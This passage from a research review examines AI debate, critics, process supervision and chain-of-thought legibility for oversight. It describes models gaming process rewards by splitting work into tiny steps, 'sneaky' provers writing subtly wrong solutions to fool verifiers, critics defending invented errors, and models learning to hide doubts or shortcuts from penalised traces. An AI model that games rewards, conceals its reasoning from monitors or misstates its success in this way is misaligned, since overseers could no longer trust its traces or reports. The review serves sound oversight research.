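The invented errors could be very specific. In one case, the critic traced a correct program line by line but skipped a line that reduced a running count, and so concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the trace. A judge that can't run the program could easily mistake such a trace for careful work.

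In a puzzle, the critic worked out the right rule and produced a row of cells identical to the proposer's. It then misread one cell in the proposer's row as a 7 instead of a 6 and objected that the colour was illegal. When the proposer quoted the row again, the critic stood by its claim. The replies put the correct evidence in front of the judge in both cases, but they didn't correct the critic.

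Sometimes an objection looks wrong because the answer key is faulty. In earlier experiments on a different programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, judges appeared to approve wrong solutions 90% of the time after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced much of this to the benchmark and found problems with 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge approved them, but the correct answer in the test was nine, so the debaters and the judge were all scored as wrong.

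A critic can also become too accepting after seeing several drafts of the same work. In *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a mathematical proof and another criticises each draft. The critic normally remembers its earlier comments. When it accepts a draft, a fresh critic with no memory of the exchange reviews that draft. On one research problem, the first critic accepted drafts seven times, and fresh critics rejected every one. Expert referees later judged the submitted proof incomplete.

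But a fresh critic isn't always right. On another problem, the system accepted a proof that relied on a claim its references didn't support, and it never accepted a third proof that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. Fresh critics were right on one problem, which isn't enough to show whether they are better at finding errors or only stricter. Schmitt and colleagues also note that the author and the critic may misread a problem in the same way, in which case more criticism is unlikely to help.

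The relationship between critic and author matters in another experiment, *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad problems, a reviewer accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised the rejected ones. There was no separate judge, so Gemini, as the author, decided what to do with the criticism.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
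|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The model that reviewed its own work caught the most errors but rejected 18 correct answers. It ignored its own criticism in 15 of these cases, and in the three where it changed the answer, the new answer was wrong. Only the more selective reviewer produced a statistically reliable gain. The comparison makes that reviewer look somewhat better than it was, because Tanveer counted the 16% of its reviews that were unreadable as acceptances. Reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. The results still show why a critic's value depends on its false alarms as well as the errors it catches, particularly if the recipient can't tell the two apart.

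### Can debate help without new evidence?

Shin (2026) argues in *The Reasoning Trap* that a debate can't make reasoning better grounded in the evidence if nobody consults that evidence again. Shin calls this grounding "faithfulness", but it is different from whether a text reflects what produced the model's answer.

Suppose copies of one model read a set of evidence, *E*, and write first drafts, *O*₀. In each later round they see only the previous round's drafts, and they replace them with new ones. The argument uses mutual information, *I*(*E*; *O*), which measures how much someone could learn about the evidence by reading the drafts. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

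*I*(*E*; *O*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*E*; *O*ₜ)

If the evidence consists of 12 studies and the first drafts describe eight, later rounds cannot recover what the other four found, and they may also lose some of the eight. If the debate ends in a vote between two verdicts, the result contains at most one bit of information about the evidence.

The theorem is sound, but it applies to few of the debates that matter for oversight. Shin accepts that rereading the evidence in each round avoids the bound. Khan's debaters could consult the story whenever they wrote, and the critic and judge in Elasky's experiments could see the problem and the solution throughout. Shin also suggests that the bound may extend to a single model's chain of thought, but a model normally still has the prompt available while it writes, so the bound usually wouldn't apply there either.

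If each round adds to the transcript instead of replacing it, the first drafts remain available and the debate loses no information. A closed debate still can't add new information about the evidence.

A more basic problem is that mutual information doesn't measure grounding. A text that states the opposite of every finding in the evidence contains as much information about the evidence as an accurate summary, because a reader who knew the findings were reversed could recover the originals. Conversely, a critic could remove an unsupported claim from a draft without rereading the evidence, for example because the claim contradicts another sentence. The draft would be better grounded but contain no more information about the evidence. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that closed debate can make reasoning more faithful to its sources.

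It also doesn't account for the judge's limited ability. In the tree problem, the minimum total of 2*n* − 1 follows from the problem statement, so the critic added no information in this mathematical sense. But the judge had missed that minimum and reached the right verdict only after the critic pointed it out. Much of the case for using critics depends on this kind of help.

Shin's experiments are more persuasive as a warning about particular debate methods. They split each response into claims and measured how well the supplied evidence supported them. Across 300 scientific claims, one debate method kept 88% of the accuracy of a model answering without debate, but its support score was 43% lower. Debate ending in a majority vote had a support score of almost zero, which is less surprising because a bare verdict contains little reasoning to support. A method that went back to the evidence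 in each round reached 98% of the no-debate support score, so it nearly eliminated the loss but did not improve on a single answer.

The automatic score may have its own errors, and the human ratings in the same study can't show whether it does, because raters agreed with one another hardly more than they would have by chance. It is still reasonable to advise that critics and judges be able to return to the source whenever a claim depends on it. Access to the source isn't enough, though, because *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that AI judges can trust an agent's own account of success over the outcome they can observe.

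## What would make a trace worth disputing?

Developers could make a model's reasoning more useful to argue over by training the model to write sound steps and rely on them, or by requiring each objection to come with evidence that a judge can check.

### Rewarding correct steps

Process supervision trains a model with feedback on its individual steps, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on grade-school problems. In the most outcome-based version, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. In the most process-based version, they trained it to imitate worked solutions written by people.

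The two versions gave wrong answers at similar rates, 23.5% and 22.3%, but their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, a false step appeared in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's and 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the model has to calculate how many he uses in two days. An outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

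Reward models, which score solutions or steps, widened the gap. A model trained only on final answers made a false step in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the correct answer, even when a reward model picked the best of 96 attempts. When training used worked solutions and rewards for correct steps, the figure was 3.8%. Both figures are rough, because raters often disagreed. Counting only errors that both raters found gives 2.1% and 0.5%, and counting any error that either found gives 22.8% and 7.1%.

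Uesato and colleagues also found that a reward model could learn to judge steps without step labels. They trained one to predict only whether the final answer was right, but its scores agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time, more often than with its own training labels (77%). They caution that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where a wrong step is less likely to make the result wrong.

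Process supervision improves validity but doesn't establish faithfulness, since, as Uesato and colleagues point out, the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning. Its main drawback is the labelling it requires. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained process reward models on PRM800K, a set of human labels for individual steps. These models consistently beat ones that score only the whole response, according to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), but annotation was a bottleneck.

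Later researchers therefore replaced the human labels with sampling, as *MM-PRM* (2025) describes. They label a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer. This is cheaper, but Zheng and colleagues partly blamed such labels for the weakness of earlier process reward models. A false step gets a good label if the model usually recovers from it.

### When step scores become the reward

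A scorer that works well on finished traces may work badly once a model is trained to score highly on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable if the scorer rewards steps that merely look plausible. *VeriGate* (2026) also cites evidence that models can exploit quirks of a process reward model without reasoning any better.

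In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using step scores on three small models. One method adds the average step score to the reward for a correct answer. Their own method uses the process reward model only to find the first error in a wrong solution, then rewards the part before it. The table gives average accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Final answer only | Average step score added | Part before the first error rewarded |
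|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Adding the average score did worse than ignoring the steps. Rewarding the part before the first error did better, but in the first version of this method, the models learned to split their work into many tiny steps so that more of the text came before the first error and earned a reward. Liu and colleagues countered this by leaving a stretch of text just before the error unrewarded. The benchmarks score only final answers, so the gains don't show that the traces became more valid.

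Rewards that make a model's answers more accurate can make its reasoning less valid. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school problems. It reached 63.7% accuracy when they rewarded only the steps, compared with 53.8% when they rewarded only the answer. But on the 45 questions where they examined the reasoning, only 22% of the step-trained model's traces were valid, meaning free of contradictions and unsupported jumps, compared with 40% of the answer-trained model's. Palandye and colleagues state in their abstract that step rewards produced more valid steps, but their results contradict this. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward did well on both measures, with 61.1% accuracy and 60% valid traces.

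The sample is tiny, since 22% of 45 traces is only ten. A plausible explanation is that the model earned credit for each matching calculation separately, so training did little to reward a coherent overall argument. Its traces were also much longer than the reference solutions. A critic would have had more to refute in the more accurate model's traces.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical study of how a step checker could learn while the model it supervises keeps changing in response. If the checker accepts a bad step, the model may build on it. During generation, unlike in a debate, rejecting a good step often does little harm because the model can try again.

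A good checker can help a weak model a great deal. A model that writes a correct next step half the time would complete ten steps without an error about once in 1,000 attempts. With a perfect checker and up to ten tries at each step, it would succeed about 99% of the time. Balcan and colleagues assume that someone can check each step from the problem and the steps before it. They also note that a trace can pass every check without making progress towards an answer.

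### Does the answer depend on the trace?

Step rewards don't directly encourage a model to use what it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, April 2026) uses two measures to test whether ordinary training on final answers does.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) shows how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace short at each token, force the model to answer, and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full trace:

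CIR = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the trace, *p*ₖ is the probability of the answer after the first *k* tokens, and *p*_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. A model that would answer £84 at any point in its trace has a CIR near zero.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) shows whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

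In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers then trained copies of the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that reasoned was about five points less accurate on average than the copies. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. The model had apparently learned to solve some puzzles without using the text it wrote, so training on final answers did not reward improvements to that text.

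Yu and colleagues propose two fixes. One is to show the model some expert traces before the usual training. They tried this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been near zero, using traces from OpenAI's o3-mini with the final answers removed. Without expert traces, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 traces, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, and with 512 traces SR reached 0.75. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. On a task about transforming a grid of numbers, the model began to write out the grid after each operation instead of restating the instructions.

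The other fix adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer and needs no expert traces. Rewarding one measure generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary training. The method takes more computation, because the trainer has to interrupt each trace at several points or consult a second model. It didn't reliably help on tasks the model could barely do.

A model could inflate its SR by repeating the question in its trace. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. CIR may have a similar weakness, since a model could raise it by withholding its answer whenever someone interrupts.

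These fixes make the answer depend more on the trace, which is one part of faithfulness, and make the trace more self-contained. They don't ensure validity, because a model can score well on both measures while relying on a false step. High scores also don't rule out an unstated influence, such as the patient's sex in the medical experiments by Bürger and colleagues, because an answer can depend on both the trace and something the trace omits.

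### Solutions that a weak checker can follow

Training on final answers can also make solutions harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model this way on grade-school mathematics. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible, though the answers were often right. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

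The researchers' remedy was a game between a prover, which wrote solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which predicted whether they were correct. The prover earned reward when the verifier accepted its solution, provided the solution was correct when it played the "helpful" role and wrong when it played the "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from both roles, so that the prover's earlier ways of getting wrong solutions accepted stopped working.

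By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they could before it, and more of the solutions were correct. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one solution, almost everything was right except the translation of a sentence into an equation. People seemed to find these later mistakes harder to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

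A verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, while one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. The method also needs problems with known answers.

The prover-verifier game makes it easier to judge whether a solution is valid, but it isn't meant to improve faithfulness. Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can verify it, regardless of the reasoning that produced it. Training for legibility lowers accuracy, a loss they call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report a loss of 20 percentage points, from 80% accuracy for the model trained only on answers to 60% for the helpful prover.

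Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable justification. Kim and Lee tried this with small models. Their solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the translator's versions scored 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this prover couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the difference.

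Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, and 99.8% of the translations did. That is much weaker than faithfulness in this report's sense, because the translator could give a completely different argument for the same answer. The translator also has to argue for the solver's wrong answers, so the verifier still has to catch those. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

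A translated solution could therefore be a good record for debating whether an answer is right but a poor one for debating why the solver chose it.

### The dilemma of rewarding critiques

Penalising a model for what its trace reveals can make the trace less revealing, which is one reason Kirchner and colleagues prefer translating a chain of thought over training the model to write a readable one.

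Suppose a developer deducts reward from Alice each time Bob refutes a step in her raw trace. Alice can avoid the penalty by making fewer mistakes, as the developer wants, but also by leaving out doubts and failed attempts or by writing steps too vague to refute. Training her on Bob's refutations would therefore make the trace look more valid, but might make it less faithful to her reasoning.

If the developer ignores Bob's objections, Alice has less reason to hide anything, but she also learns nothing from them. Rewarding only her final answers may teach her to take shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that such rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then check it, because this earns the same reward as deriving it. According to the paper, no controlled training experiment has tested this yet. The proposed remedy is to penalise bad methods during training, but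 that again gives Alice more reason to hide them.

The trade-off is probably worse for some kinds of objection than for others. If Bob refutes 6 × 4 = 26, Alice can do the multiplication correctly about as easily as she can hide it. But if Bob quotes a line in which Alice decides to copy the answer from a note, she can drop the line more easily than she can give up the shortcut. The objections from which a judge learns most about Alice's motives are therefore the riskiest to turn into rewards.

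A cautious developer could reward critics and solvers for disputes over shown solutions, and use critiques of raw traces only to audit the model. Bob could still practise on raw traces from models that have finished training. The developer would give up a possible source of feedback on Alice's reasoning, and the separation might not be complete. If the developer kept retraining Alice until an audit found nothing, the retraining would reward concealment.

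The extra rewards that Yu and colleagues propose also influence what the model writes in its trace. They depend on whether the model needs the text and whether another model can follow it, not on whether the model admits anything embarrassing. That may make them safer, but the experiments don't test whether models trained this way still disclose hints or shortcuts.

### Objections that come with a witness

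A developer can also make disputes more reliable without changing the trace. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires each critique to include a witness, which is proof of an error that a judge can check by reading only a short part of the answer. A witness could be a counterexample to a claimed result, a test that a program fails, or two statements that contradict each other. The three-node tree that exposed the faulty program in Elasky and colleagues' experiment would qualify.

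The judge checks the witness, *w*, against the question, *q*, and the answer, *a*, within a fixed budget of effort, *B*:

Check(*w*; *q*, *a*, *B*) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved}

The judge must never uphold an invalid witness, but may leave a claim unresolved if checking it would take too long. An upheld witness therefore proves that there is an error, but the absence of one shows only that the critics who examined the answer did not prove an error.

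A critic can complain that the answer is incorrect, that the question is badly posed, or that the answer is too obscure to check within the budget. A critic who complains of obscurity has to identify the gap, such as an undefined symbol or a major claim with no justification. Because obscurity is a valid complaint, a model can lose for giving an answer that is too vague to refute.

Marro and colleagues tried the protocol on eight models, which wrote 352 mathematics questions and gave 2,464 answers to one another's. The model that wrote a question also criticised the answers to it. The two sides could then debate the objection for up to five turns each, and the other six models voted. If the vote wasn't unanimous, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided. This took them about 90 hours in total, and the computing cost about $3,300.

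Weak models seemed to judge well. When a single model replaced the human judges, even one as old as GPT-3.5, the ranking of the eight models barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98. The weak models also consistently agreed with the human verdicts, which matters because a ranking averages over many disputes and can hide individual mistakes.

The researchers also used GPT-5.4's judgments as a stand-in for the truth. These matched each model's critiques 88% to 96% of the time, although the models' accuracy on their own answers ranged from 16% to 99%. This suggests that identifying an error is easier than avoiding one.

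The critics still missed some errors. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question, using only answers that no critic had proved wrong. It found that 160 pairs (4.2%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was probably wrong. Contradictions appeared in 14% to 18% of pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but in at most 0.4% of pairs from leading models. This check can't detect cases where two models gave the same wrong answer.

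Marro and colleagues say that a verified witness shows the answer is incorrect. This is too strong if the witness exposes only an error in the steps leading to a numerical answer, because the answer itself may still be right.

In the protocol, the debaters dispute finished answers. A sensible rule for raw traces would require Bob to prove that a step is false and to identify a later line that relies on it. He could then no longer win by quoting a mistake that Alice had already corrected.

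Witnesses help a judge assess validity, but they don't show whether the trace is faithful. They also work only where errors have short proofs. Marro and colleagues exclude subjective questions, and it would be hard to write a short witness showing that a diagnosis overlooked an alternative.

### Proofs, tool outputs and typed records

A program can check each step of a formal proof, so the judge doesn't have to. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a short example proving that if *A* is true, then *B* implies *A*. The proof assumes *A*, then assumes *B*, repeats *A* from its first line, and concludes that *B* implies *A*. Each line names the rule and the earlier lines it uses. If Bob says that a line doesn't follow, a program can settle the dispute without weighing anyone's arguments.

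A formal proof gives the strongest guarantee of validity among these remedies, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. If they wanted the price of six tickets, a valid proof about five doesn't establish it. Balcan and colleagues point out that formal methods don't extend to many of the areas where people use language models. A formal proof also isn't evidence of how the model found its answer.

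*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a less demanding option, in which a program checks each step against a declared description of that kind of step's inputs and outputs. Unlike a process reward model, the program needs no step labels and doesn't have to predict whether the step is good. But it can check only what the description specifies. For example, it could confirm that a step returned a price in pounds without confirming that it was the price the customer asked for. The paper also mentions recent work that uses formal tools to train learned step checkers. This reduces the need for human labels but doesn't give the certainty of a proof.

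Tool outputs can settle factual disputes in a similar way, since Bob can run the tool again. This improves validity where the tool is reliable and the result repeatable. It helps only a little with faithfulness, because the log shows that Alice received the result but not that she used it. Rerunning the tool takes computing time, and Bob needs access to the same tools and data.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a structured record for reasoning that no program can check. For each claim, the system records its type, the evidence for it, the assumption that links the evidence to the claim, the tests it has passed or failed, any missing evidence, and the verdict. For example, an argument about music lessons might start from the observation that children who take lessons get better marks. "Lessons raise marks" is a different kind of claim and needs evidence about cause and effect. "Schools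 should offer lessons" also needs a judgement about costs and priorities.

A record like this could help Bob find omissions, because an empty field for missing evidence gives him something specific to challenge. It could also stop Alice from switching between two kinds of claim when he presses her.

Chang and Chang add a rule that the system may not store a memory or approve a plan without a record and a verdict. In their example, a system plans a flood rescue and predicts that a route will succeed, although its own scores show that the prediction has weak support. The record marks the plan as on hold and includes a request for a drone observation. The system then revises the claim and approves a different route. Earlier entries stay in the record, so a critic can see what changed.

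This rule makes the system's actions depend on the record, which is a limited kind of faithfulness. But the record doesn't show how the model decided what to write, and the model could fill in the fields to justify a choice it had already made. The proposal would also add work to every important decision. Chang and Chang specify an evaluation but leave running it to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the records help anyone make better decisions.

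### Testing a disputed step on the model

None of these forms of evidence shows whether a false step changed the model's answer, but an experiment on the model could. The organisers of a debate would let the model continue many times from the disputed step as written and many times from a corrected version. If the model answered £86 in 49 of 50 continuations after writing 6 × 4 = 26, and £84 in 48 of 50 after writing 6 × 4 = 24, the judge could be confident that the step mattered. Deleting the step would be a cruder test, because a capable model might work out the missing result again.

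This is a proposal, since no published debate appears to have given a judge this kind of evidence, but parts of it exist. Yu and colleagues cut traces short to see whether the answer changes, and Liu and colleagues let a model try again from just before its first error.

Liu and colleagues tested a model on 30 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. On eight problems, every attempt failed, but the model later found the correct answer when it continued from the sound opening of a failed attempt. They conclude that the model often had the knowledge to solve the problem but went wrong partway through. But the comparison was uneven because they ran 32 continuations from each opening, or as many as 1,024 for a single problem. A model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem would fail 32 times in a row about 91% of the time, but succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 95% of the time.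 Some of the eight successes could have come from the extra attempts alone. A debate would need equal numbers of continuations in each condition.

Narrowing the dispute to one step first would reduce the computation needed. Testing that step with 50 continuations from each of the two versions would take 100 continuations, while Du and colleagues would need 15,000 to measure every step of a 300-step trace.

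The debate would need a rule about who writes the corrected step. Bob could slip a hint into his version, such as the final answer he wants, and then present the changed answer as proof that the original step was decisive. The rule could let Alice approve the wording, or limit the edit to the number or claim in dispute.

The test would give the judge evidence about faithfulness, specifically whether the answer depends on a particular step. Bob would still have to prove that the step is false, and the test wouldn't reveal influences that the trace leaves out. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the model might have ignored the step or used it and then silently corrected the mistake. For most commercial models, the company would have to run the test and publish the counts.
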